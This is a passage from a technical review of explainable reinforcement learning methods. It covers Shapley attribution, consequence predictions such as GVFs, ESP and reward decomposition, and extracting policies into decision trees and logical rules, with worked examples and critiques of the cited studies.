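Overlapping features can change the ranking. Take the door example and add a third feature that is an exact copy of A. The agent behaves as before, but the copy now adds nothing if A comes first, and A adds nothing if the copy comes first. The credits become:

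| Feature | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Copy of A | | 0.18 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.23 |

B now appears to be the most important feature, although the agent has not changed. A list of 529 features is likely to contain many near-copies, such as several distances to enemies in the same place, so it is safer to give credit to groups of related features than to rank features one by one. Credit can also shift between features when a surrogate is used. If two distances predict equally well, separately fitted surrogates may rely on different ones, and SHAP will then give different explanations of the same agent.

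SVERL can give credit to a feature the policy ignores, because the credit reflects the information in the feature. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car follows the direction on each road sign and ignores the distance. It passes two signs, one pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 2 miles. The distance alone is enough to tell which sign the car is at, and therefore which way it will turn, so SVERL gives direction and distance a credit of 0.25 each for the right turn.

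SHAP usually fills in each missing feature with values from other states, regardless of the known features. For the car, this gives direction a credit of 0.5 and distance 0, which matches how the policy works. However, it also creates impossible states. It would evaluate the policy at a sign pointing right with a distance of 2 miles, and no such sign exists. In Door Key, it could put the level's only key both in the agent's hand and on the floor. A neural network will still output an action for such a state, but the action is arbitrary because the network never trained on anything like it, and the credits then depend partly on these actions.

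Each approach therefore has a drawback when features are correlated. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's approach because networks tend to use every input at least a little, so features with no effect are rare. But crediting unused features is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a policy relies on a particular shortcut. Another option is to add causal relations, so that when one feature determines another, the credit goes to the source, but these relations must be known in advance.

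### What attribution leaves unanswered

A Shapley value compares the current state with an average, so it does not show what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose speed is the only feature, and a car brakes with probability 0.8 at its current speed of 50 and 0.5 on average. Speed gets a credit of +0.3 whether the car brakes more the faster it goes or brakes most at 50 and less at 60.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, any method whose credits add up to the total and combine linearly, as SHAP's do, can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, such as how its output responds to small changes or whether it relies on a spurious feature. The theorem does not show that such methods always fail. For a clearly defined question,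 Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model many times on chosen inputs can work better. For the car, that would mean checking how often it brakes at 49, 51 and 60.

Another limit of outcome values is that they measure what the agent gains from knowing a feature, which can be very different from the feature's effect on the world. If a strong wind slows a boat down whichever way it steers, hiding the wind from the agent changes neither its steering nor its return. *BXRL* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of SVERL on these grounds, because a feature central to how the environment works can get no credit if it is irrelevant to the agent's decisions.

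It is also easy to invent a convincing story for any set of Shapley values. In their 2023 paper on a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the credits for the x- and y-coordinates and interpreted the swapped values. They later corrected the error and attributed their interpretation to having looked at only some of the feature combinations. They now advise treating such explanations as hypotheses to validate. In Minesweeper, for example, unopened squares with mines under them got negative credit for the outcome, which suggested that seeing them as unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The researchers checked this by calculating the credits for opening each square, which were positive. But this check also relies on assigning credit to features. Changing what the agent sees on those squares and recording which square it opens would be a more direct test.

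## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

A Shapley value measures what a feature of the current state adds to a decision, but people often explain a choice by its expected consequences. A driver might take the longer road because it uses less fuel. An agent's action values summarise the future, but each is a single number. If firing the left engine has a value of 41.2 and firing the right has a value of 40.8, the values don't show whether the left engine saves fuel or makes a crash less likely. Several methods therefore predict the consequences separately, as readable features, and compare them between actions.

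### Predicting the total of any feature

A *general value function* (GVF) is an action value with some other quantity in place of reward. It gives the expected discounted total of a feature F if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

$$Q_F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Bigr]$$

F can be the fuel burned at each step, the number of enemies destroyed, or anything else a program can compute. If F is 1 at every step of a game and there is no discounting, the GVF is the expected number of moves left. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) used GVFs to let a robot learn many predictions from its sensors at once. In this version, a prediction can also have its own end point, such as the halfway mark of a race.

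Suppose a ship can attack an enemy directly or go round behind it first. The direct attack burns 2 units of fuel on each of two steps and destroys the enemy on the second. Going round burns 1 unit on each of three steps and destroys the enemy on the third. The game then ends. With γ at 0.9, and 10 points for an enemy minus 1 for each unit of fuel, the totals are:

| | Attack directly | Go round |
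|---|---|---|
| Fuel used | 2 + 1.8 = 3.80 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Enemies destroyed | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Action value | 9.00 − 3.80 = 5.20 | 8.10 − 2.71 = 5.39 |

Going round is better by 0.19. It gains 1.09 by saving fuel and loses 0.90 by destroying the enemy later.

A researcher can learn GVFs like these for any existing agent, but the agent may not use them to choose its actions. It could go around out of habit, and the prediction that this saves fuel would still be correct. The predictions explain the choice only if the agent uses them to make it.

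### Building the predictions into the agent

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed an agent that works this way. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model has two networks. The first predicts a GVF for each engineered feature, and the second, the combining function C, turns those predictions into an action value:

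$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = C\bigl(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\bigr)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value. Its predictions are about its own future behaviour, hence "self-prediction".

The first network learns to match the features observed at the current step plus γ times its own prediction for the next step. The combining function learns from reward, as in the standard algorithm DQN. Errors in the action value change only the combining function, so they can't turn a fuel prediction into a number that helps earn reward but no longer predicts fuel.

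The method is circular because the agent's actions depend on predictions of its own future actions. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the features carry enough information and certain training settings are right, a version that stores its values in tables still reaches the best policy, with predictions as close to correct as desired. They have no such proof for versions that use neural networks.

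### Dividing a preference among features

If the combining function is a weighted sum, as in the ship example, dividing the difference between two actions is simple. A neural network has no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*. They start from the predictions for the less preferred action b, move in a straight line to those for the preferred action a, and average how sensitive the value is to each feature along the way:

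$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C\bigl(x_b + \alpha(x_a - x_b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two lists of predictions. Feature $i$ contributes $\theta_i$ times the difference between its two predictions, and the contributions add up to the difference in action value.

For example, let the value be the number of surviving units multiplied by the damage each one does. Action b leads to 1 unit doing 1 damage, for a value of 1, and action a leads to 3 units doing 2 damage each, for a value of 6. Along the line between these outcomes, the sensitivity to the number of units equals the damage per unit, which averages 1.5, so the increase of 2 units contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. The sensitivity to damage per unit equals the number of units, which averages 2, so the increase of 1 damage per unit contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Together they account for the difference of 5.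 Shapley values would give the same split here, though not in general.

Using the rejected action as the starting point avoids having to decide how the agent would act if it could not see some features. But the points along the line mix two futures, and some may be combinations that no action would produce.

With many features, even a correct division is too long to read. Lin and colleagues therefore show a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose the contributions are +5, +3, +1, −4 and −2. The disadvantages total 6, so the explanation needs both +5 and +3. Adding the largest advantages first always finds a smallest set. The explanation leaves out the +1, so it shows enough to justify the preference but not everything that affected it.

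### How well the agents played

Lin and colleagues tested ESP in Cart Pole, in Lunar Lander (landing a small rocket on a pad) and in Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send soldiers down two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One version of the agent had 17 features and another had 131. The 17 features were the damage that each of three unit types does to each of four bases, which base ends the game weakest, and whether the game reaches its limit of 40 waves.

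Across ten training runs in each game, ESP agents performed as well as ordinary DQN agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and as well or better in Tug of War. The 17-feature agent consistently won nearly 100% of its Tug of War games, although only against the one opponent it trained with. An agent with the same two networks but no training on the features failed to learn when all information had to pass through 17 numbers. The features therefore helped the agent learn without reducing its performance.

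The explanations were most informative when the agent was wrong. In one Cart Pole state, the cart was near the right edge and the agent pushed left, mainly to stay on the track. In the mirror image of that state, it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. In the explanation, the pole's angle ranked first and the edge had too little weight, which suggests that the agent had seldom been near the left edge in training.

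In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane. It could afford a defence but bought only one building and lost. It predicted that more buildings would protect the base, but gave more weight to damage it hoped to do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the training opponent, which had never beaten the agent with an attack like this. They recommend training against more varied opponents, which would also test that diagnosis. They chose these examples themselves and did not measure how often the explanations would help someone find a mistake.

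### Splitting the reward into named parts

Often the reward is already a sum of parts with plain meanings, such as a penalty for crashing and a cost for fuel. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents to learn a separate action value for each part c, with the total as their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Subtraction then splits the difference in value between two actions into parts, without integrated gradients. This method is a special case of ESP in which the features are the parts of the reward, the combining function adds them up, and the features and the total reward use the same discount factor. In the ship example, the two methods give the same result because the game scores enemies and fuel at fixed rates.

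The methods differ when the reward carries little information about how the agent earned it. In Tug of War, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it can't be split into useful parts. ESP can still describe the damage to each base, but it has to learn how damage relates to winning.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also list disadvantages to go with the minimal set of advantages. In the earlier example, removing the +3 would leave only +5, and it takes both disadvantages, totalling 6, to outweigh that. The list therefore includes both, to show why the +3 is needed.

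The parts have to be learned together. An earlier method, HRA, trained each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that part alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The "treasure" part valued a step into the wall as if the agent would take the treasure next, and the "gold" part valued it as if the agent would fetch some gold, although the agent could not do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by updating every part for the action the whole agent would take next, and proved that a table-based version converges to the correct values.

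The separate parts of the action value also exposed a training bug that could not be seen in the overall value. The HRA agent in Lunar Lander predicted large positive totals for penalties that can never be positive, and the researchers traced this to the optimiser amplifying small early errors.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also found that *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards for things like slowing down near the pad, determined almost all of the Lunar Lander agent's choices. The crash penalty hardly mattered, even close to the ground. They treat this as a warning, but it has a less worrying explanation. Each comparison changes only one action, after which the agent returns to its normal policy. If the agent can recover from one bad step, the risk of crashing is about the same for both actions, so the crash penalty cancels out of the comparison, however much it shaped the policy as a whole.

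Reward decomposition has remained in use since Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tried its bar charts on non-experts in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (2019). *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applied it to a robot arm and a flying robot, whereas earlier work had used toy examples and Atari games. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists it among the methods for wireless networks.

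### When the consequences are expected

A discounted total does not show when an outcome is expected. In the ship example, the total of 0.81 enemies destroyed meant that one enemy was certain to be destroyed two steps later, but an 81% chance of destroying one immediately would have given the same total.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value by time step instead. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a chest worth 4. With γ at 0.95, the two values are close:

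| | Next step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The drone would collect 4 points either way and prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict rewards step by step. In the runs whose scores they report, the retrained agents did slightly better than the originals in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, though they had also had more training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared the predictions for firing and for doing nothing. The agent predicted a reward sooner if it fired and a little later if it did nothing, and after that the predictions were the same. This is probably because an agent that doesn't fire will do so a moment later anyway, so the choice matters much less than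 it might seem.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) does the same for any feature. If the feature is an event, the prediction for each future step is the probability that the event happens at that step. If exactly one event happens at every step and each event has a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward also recovers the reward decomposition.

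One test used a taxi that burns fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. A single action value would not have shown that one less unit of fuel changed the plan.

Splitting by both feature and time produces many numbers. For example, 17 features over 40 steps would give 680 for each action, so someone has to choose which to show. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents through a language model, can split the reward in both ways.

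### When predicted consequences mislead

Ruggeri and colleagues checked their taxi predictions against exact calculations and call the explanations reliable. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, equivalent to a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. However, for actions the taxi chose, the worst prediction of whether it would be moving at a given step was off by 28 percentage points on average across runs. For actions it did not choose, the figure was 78 points. Comparing two actions always requires a prediction for one the agent would not take, so small average errors do not guarantee an accurate explanation of a particular decision. In a simulator, one can check a prediction by taking the action, letting the agent play on, repeating this many times and averaging the totals, which is how Lin and colleagues measured their own errors.

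Some prediction errors are obvious without a simulator. For example, the 131-feature Tug of War agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a function to the network that rules out negative outputs, but that would remove the impossible values without making the predictions accurate. The combining function uses the predictions even when they are wrong. An explanation can therefore add up and correctly describe how the agent reached its decision while being wrong about what would happen next.

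The features also need to cover whatever determines the value. Suppose the ship's features included fuel but not whether the ship survives. A ship that sinks early burns little fuel, so the combining function could learn to treat low fuel use as a bad sign. The agent would then appear to avoid an action because it used too little fuel, when the real danger was sinking. A similar problem appeared in Tug of War, where the worse of two actions had the higher predicted future income because it made the game last longer. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by including how the episode ends among the features.

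An explanation that used the reward as its only feature would cover everything that matters to the agent's choice, but it wouldn't show why one action is expected to earn more reward than another. The best features are more detailed than the reward but simpler than the raw state, and choosing them is mostly a matter of judgement.

The combining function is the hardest part to interpret. Each set of weights applies only to one pair of actions in one state. In the example with units and damage, extra damage is worth more when there are more units, so a reader who learned its importance from one decision could be wrong about the next. A weighted sum would use the same weights in every state, but it may not be flexible enough to play well. For the 131-feature agent, Lin and colleagues had to spread a single explanation over 11 groups of charts.

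### Contrasting trajectories to explain a learned reward

All of these methods assume the reward is known. A reward function learned from human demonstrations or judgements is often a neural network with no named parts, and people may want to know what it rewards before they let an agent pursue it.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward function with pairs of short trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair start in the same state but follow different actions, and the viewer sees the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the viewer might guess that the function penalises swerving. But it might instead penalise being near the other lane, so the viewer needs several pairs to tell which.

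The experiment used a grid that represents a burning building. The agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. The researchers trained the agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 episodes of its play, and used a standard method to infer a new reward function from the recordings. The pairs were meant to explain the inferred function.

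A good pair, by their criteria, has very different rewards but similar paths, is short, differs from earlier pairs, starts when the choice matters, and includes an alternative that earns a high reward. They combined these six criteria into a weighted score and compared three ways of generating the alternative. The first searches a tree of possible action sequences. The second makes three moves that depart from the original path and then follows the agent's policy. The third moves at random.

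| Method | Average score | Seconds per pair | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.8 |
| Depart, then follow the policy | 1.32 | 5.46 | 5.0 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.4 |

To measure how much a person could learn from the pairs, Wehner and colleagues used a neural network as a stand-in. It received 46 engineered features of each trajectory, such as the average distance to the nearest person and the number of steps spent on the four middle squares. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards of trajectories it had not seen.

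The network learned most from the tree-search pairs and least from the random ones, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded about 0.60, so the predictions explained at most about 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that this was because there were too few examples, the features lost information, and the reward function itself was noisy. The most important criterion was a large difference in reward between the two trajectories.

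When a linear model replaced the network, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the pairs that departed from the policy and then followed it worked better than those from the tree search. The best way to generate pairs therefore depends on the learner, and the researchers did not test any people. They also did not compare the pairs with single trajectories labelled with their rewards, so the experiment shows that some contrasts are more useful for learning than others, but not that contrasts are more useful than ordinary examples.

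## Rewriting a policy as trees or rules over features

An explanation of one action gives little idea of what the agent would do in other states. To cover every state, researchers rewrite the whole policy as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program over engineered features. A person can follow such a policy by hand, and software can check it for mistakes. Most rewritten policies are surrogate models that copy an existing agent, so their usefulness for understanding that agent depends on how well they copy it.

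### How VIPER copies an agent

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action. Each question compares one feature with a threshold. To build a tree from recorded play, a standard algorithm tries many features and thresholds, keeps the question that best separates the agent's actions, and then repeats this within each of the two groups the question creates.

The simplest way to get training examples is to record the agent's own play, but a tree trained only on these recordings often fails. Suppose an agent always keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The recordings contain no examples of steering back from the verge, so if a few small mistakes take the tree there, it hasn't learned how to recover. DAGGER, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the agent would have done in each situation the tree reaches.

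Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAGGER to decision trees and called the result VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes how each round works:

1. The current tree plays some episodes, and the program records the states it reaches. In the first round, the agent itself plays.
2. The agent gives the action it would take in each of those states.
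3. The program adds these labelled states to the examples from earlier rounds.
4. It trains a new tree on the whole collection, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost more.

VIPER then keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The weight of a state comes from the agent's action values:

$$w(s) = q(s,\pi(s)) - \min_a q(s,a)$$

Here π(s) is the agent's choice in state s, so the weight is the value of that choice minus the value of the worst action. Suppose a tree has room for one more question, which could correct its action either in 50 states in open space, where the two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, or in 2 states at the edge of a cliff, where they are worth 10 and 0. DAGGER counts mistakes, so it would correct the 50 open-space states. VIPER compares 50 × 0.1 = 5 with 2 × 10 = 20, so it would correct the 2 cliff states.

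The weight reflects the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the tree makes. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10 even if the tree's only mistake is to choose the second action instead of the first.

Bastani and colleagues found that VIPER's trees could be about a tenth of the size of DAGGER's. They tested VIPER on a version of Pong with object positions in place of pixels, a toy game based on Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In all three, the tree performed as well as the original network.

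Small trees also make formal proofs practical. For the toy game, Bastani and colleagues turned a network with 600 neurons into a tree with 31 nodes and used an automatic solver to check whether the tree could ever let the ball leave the arena. The solver took less than five seconds and found an error when the ball started on the right. The error went away when they made the paddle slightly longer. Such a proof covers only the tree, so the guarantee holds only if the tree controls the agent instead of the network.

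*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER doesn't always find the best tree for a given size. More fundamentally, some policies don't fit into a tree at all. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree can only approximate the agent badly, the tree also plays badly.

### SCoBots: from objects to a tree

Whether a policy fits into a small tree depends heavily on the features. Delfosse and colleagues designed their SCoBots agents with this in mind. A SCoBots agent works in stages:

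- It takes a list of objects with their types, sizes, colours and orientations, and their current and previous positions. In the experiments the lists came from OCAtari.
- It applies relation functions, such as distance and velocity, to the objects.
- A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from the results, using PPO.
- VIPER turns the trained network into a decision tree, which replaces it.

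The tree and the network therefore have the same inputs. This avoids one weakness of the StarCraft study, whose surrogate could use distances that the agent's network never computed. The tree could still rely on a different feature from the network when two features carry the same information.

A person can also guide the agent by removing features or actions that seem unnecessary, or by adding rewards based on the features. Delfosse and colleagues compared agents with and without such guidance to agents that learned from pixels. The scores are averages over three training runs of 20 million frames each:

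| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBots without guidance | SCoBots with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues are roughly right to conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents in every game, but the guided agents did clearly worse in Boxing. Boxing was the only game in which the researchers removed the objects' previous positions, and without those the agent can't tell which way its opponent is moving. The conversion to a tree could also explain the lower score, since the table of scores doesn't show which figures come from trees and which from networks.

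The pixel agents were also fairly weak baselines. In an older version of the games, the researchers' own pixel agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far more than any agent in the table. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer version randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time and the agents in the table trained on full rewards rather than clipped ones. Still, the results show only that an agent limited to readable features can match an ordinary pixel agent under the same conditions, not that it can match the best one.

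Some of the gains from guidance came from extra rewards. In Skiing, where the reward for gates comes only at the end, agents without guidance did worse than random play. When first given an extra reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate, the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed then got it moving again.

The finished trees are easy to check one decision at a time. In Pong, for example, the path through the tree showed that the agent relied on the position of its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Later experiments that changed the game confirmed this shortcut.

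### Why trees need relations and networks don't

Removing the relation functions hurt the networks only in Seaquest, but it hurt the trees in far more games. Pong shows why, since a simple rule for playing it compares the positions of the ball and the paddle. The paddle moves up if the ball is higher and down otherwise.

If the vertical distance between ball and paddle is a feature, a tree needs only one test, whether the distance is above zero. If it has only the two positions, it has to test each one separately. For example, it can check whether the paddle is in row 1 and, if so, whether the ball is above row 1, then do the same for each of the other rows. On a chart of ball position against paddle position, the correct boundary is a diagonal line, but each test can only split the chart horizontally or vertically, so the tree has to build the diagonal as a staircase. With n rows, it needs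 at least 2n − 1 end points to be right everywhere, which is 15 for 8 rows. The paddle in Pong has 157 possible positions. If the ball had the same range, the tree would need 313 end points, compared with two when it uses the distance.

A smaller tree can approximate the staircase, but it will make its mistakes near the diagonal, where the ball and paddle are almost level and a good player spends much of its time.

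A network avoids this because each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit with a weight of 1 on the ball's vertical position and −1 on the paddle's computes the vertical distance between them directly.

A large or inaccurate tree is weak evidence that the agent's policy is complicated, because the policy may be simple in terms of a feature missing from the tree's inputs.

### Learning logical rules from play

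Rules can be easier to read than a tree because each rule can be read on its own. *Inductive logic programming* methods search for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in several tasks, including a simulated warehouse.

In the warehouse, two robots move around an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves. At any time, two shelves are wanted for delivery, and the robots have to carry them to a goal cell and then put them back. Each robot sees a 7-by-7 area around itself and can move forward, turn left or right, or load or unload a shelf. The robots earn a reward only for a delivery.

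A *feature map* translates each observation into a list of facts. In this case, the facts cover four things:

- whether the robot is carrying nothing, a wanted shelf or an unwanted shelf
- the direction and distance of any wanted shelf in view
- the direction and distance of the other robot
- the direction and distance of any goal cell

Each recorded step becomes an example made up of the facts, the action the robot took and the three actions it didn't take. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that leads from the facts to the right action and rules out the others. One robot's rules include this one:

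`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

Read from right to left, it means that the robot should move forward if a wanted shelf is to the north, the robot is carrying nothing, and the shelf is at most one cell away. Veronese and colleagues find this sensible because moving forward takes the robot north to the shelf, but that is true only if the robot is facing north, and no feature records its direction. A robot facing south would follow the same rule and move away from the shelf.

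Other rules are harder to interpret. In one, a robot with a wanted shelf moves forward whenever the other robot is in view to the east at a distance of at least 0. Every distance is at least 0, so the distance condition has no effect, and it isn't clear why the other robot's position should matter.

### How much the rules explain

Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for rules of this kind. The most important is the *activation rate*. For an action a, it is

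$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules permit } a}{\text{steps where the agent takes } a}$$

In the warehouse, the activation rate of the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The researchers take this as evidence that the rules come to match the robots' behaviour more closely, and the direction of the change supports that. But even at the end, in roughly 70% of cases the robot did something the rules didn't permit.

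The true figure may be worse, because the paper defines the rate for a whole set of rules as the sum of the rates for the individual actions. With four actions, that sum could reach 400%, and a total of 30% would mean an average of less than 8% per action.

The features probably account for some of the gap. The rate rose substantially for loading but barely changed for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because they are interchangeable, since three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. The lack of a heading feature is at least as good an explanation, because a robot needs to know which way it is facing to decide how to move, but not to decide whether to pick up a shelf. The features also leave out unwanted shelves and empty storage spaces, although a robot has to find somewhere to put a shelf after delivering it.

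The activation rate would also be hard to interpret even if it were high, because it counts how often the rules permit the agent's action but doesn't penalise them for permitting other actions too. Rules that always permitted every action would score 100% without explaining any of the agent's choices. Suppose a robot loads a shelf on 10 steps out of 100, and the rules permit loading on 60 steps, including all 10 of those. The activation rate for loading is 100%, although the robot did something else on 50 of the 60 steps.

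For the same reason, the 30% figure is hard to judge. If the rules picked one action at random at every step, each action would have an activation rate of 25%. If they usually permitted no action but were right whenever they permitted one, 30% would be a useful partial explanation. Reporting how often the agent takes an action when the rules permit it, which is 17% in the loading example, would distinguish these cases.

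An activation rate can also fall because the agent has stopped using an action. In a second task, two agents defend a target from an adversary. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero during training because it had almost stopped moving vertically, which left too few examples to learn rules from.

### Counting mentions and comparing rules

*Feature coverage* is the share of the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. The robot whose rules are quoted above has ten rules, with 24 mentions of features between them if the numerical comparisons are left out:

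| Feature | Mentions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is carrying | 10 | 42% |
| Wanted shelves | 8 | 33% |
| Goal cells | 3 | 12.5% |
| The other robot | 3 | 12.5% |

Coverage treats a rule that applies at every step the same as one that never applies, so it measures how often a feature appears in the rules, not how much it influences behaviour. Splitting one rule into two that together mean the same thing would also change the coverage values.

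Veronese and colleagues ran a better test of influence. They randomly changed the values of one feature at a time, for example replacing "carrying a wanted shelf" with "carrying an unwanted shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. Changing what the robot carries or where the wanted shelves are lowered the rate most, and changing the other robot's position lowered it least. They conclude that the feature for the other robot could probably be dropped, which is reasonable if the goal is shorter rules. But the test changed only the facts given to the rules, so the robots themselves might still respond to each other in ways the rules don't capture.

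The other two measures compare sets of rules, either from different agents or from the same agent at different points in training. *Syntactic distance* compares the wording of the rules. For each action, it is the fraction of distinct rules across both sets that appear in only one set. *Semantic distance* is the same fraction calculated over the actions that the two sets permit in a given state. If one set permits moving forward and turning left, and the other permits only moving forward, they share one of two actions and the distance is 0.5.

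Syntactic and semantic distance can differ completely. Distances in the warehouse run from 0 to 3 cells, so "a wanted shelf at most 3 cells north" and "a wanted shelf at least 0 cells north" are always either both true or both false. Their syntactic distance is 1, the maximum, but their semantic distance is 0. This makes semantic distance the more useful measure. During training in the warehouse, semantic distance fell for every action except turning right, while syntactic distance hardly changed. The fall in semantic distance suggests that the two robots came to behave more alike.

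In the defence task, the rules for the two defenders were almost as far from each other as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think each defender covered a different landmark. That could well be true, but rules that fit poorly can also differ by chance. Learning two sets of rules from separate recordings of the same agent would show how much distance to expect from chance alone.

### Readable trees over unreadable features

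A tree can also copy an agent well and still explain very little. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 for tasks with two actions. It uses Shapley values to choose the examples for a surrogate. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner.

A network first compresses the screen images into 16 numbers. The method calculates how much each number contributes to the agent's choice in each recorded state, then uses these contributions to group the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it looks for a state about equally far from both centres, where the agent is presumably close to switching between two actions. It then trains a tree or a regression model on these states and the actions the agent would choose in them.

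This leaves very few examples, since Ms. Pac-Man's 9 actions give 36 pairs and Road Runner's 18 actions give 153. The chosen states also may not be close decisions, because a cluster need not correspond to one action, and a state can be equally far from two centres while being closest to a third.

The main problem, though, is that the features are hard to interpret. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695, and then chooses action 7. Anyone can follow these steps, but they don't show whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The researchers acknowledge that the features "lack explicit semantic meanings" and hope to use vision-language models to find better ones. For now, the tree describes only the last step of the agent's decision and doesn't explain the network that computes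 the features.

*ReShap*, a follow-up, drops the search for boundary states and trains the surrogate on every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes. The Shapley values now only help describe the result. Trees trained on the few boundary states had already scored close to or slightly above most of the agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new trees matched the returns of two agents almost exactly, and in Road Runner they earned 99% and 103% of the agents' returns. A third agent, trained with A2C, chose the same action in every state in both games, so its tree had no branches and copied it perfectly.

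The Atari features still had no names, but *ReShap* also covers Lunar Lander, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One path in a Lunar Lander tree fires the main engine if the craft's vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. This path explains a decision in physical terms, since the craft slows its descent when it is falling and not turning much in the positive direction. However, the published trees stop after three questions, while the researchers measured performance with the full trees, so a reader doesn't see the full policy that was tested.

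The surrogates also copied these agents less successfully. The table shows their returns as a percentage of the original agent's, for three training algorithms:

| Surrogate | PPO agent | A2C agent | DQN agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 82% | 55% | 46% |
| Logistic regression | 99% | 45% | 198% |
| Linear regression | −258% | −599% | −1,471% |

Linear regression was bound to struggle because it predicts the number of the action. The left engine is action 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine. *ReShap* adds that small errors build up over an episode until the craft crashes. VIPER's training loop is designed to prevent this kind of failure, but *ReShap* collects states only from the agent's play, not the surrogate's. It would be easy to test whether VIPER would have produced better trees here.

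### Agreement and performance

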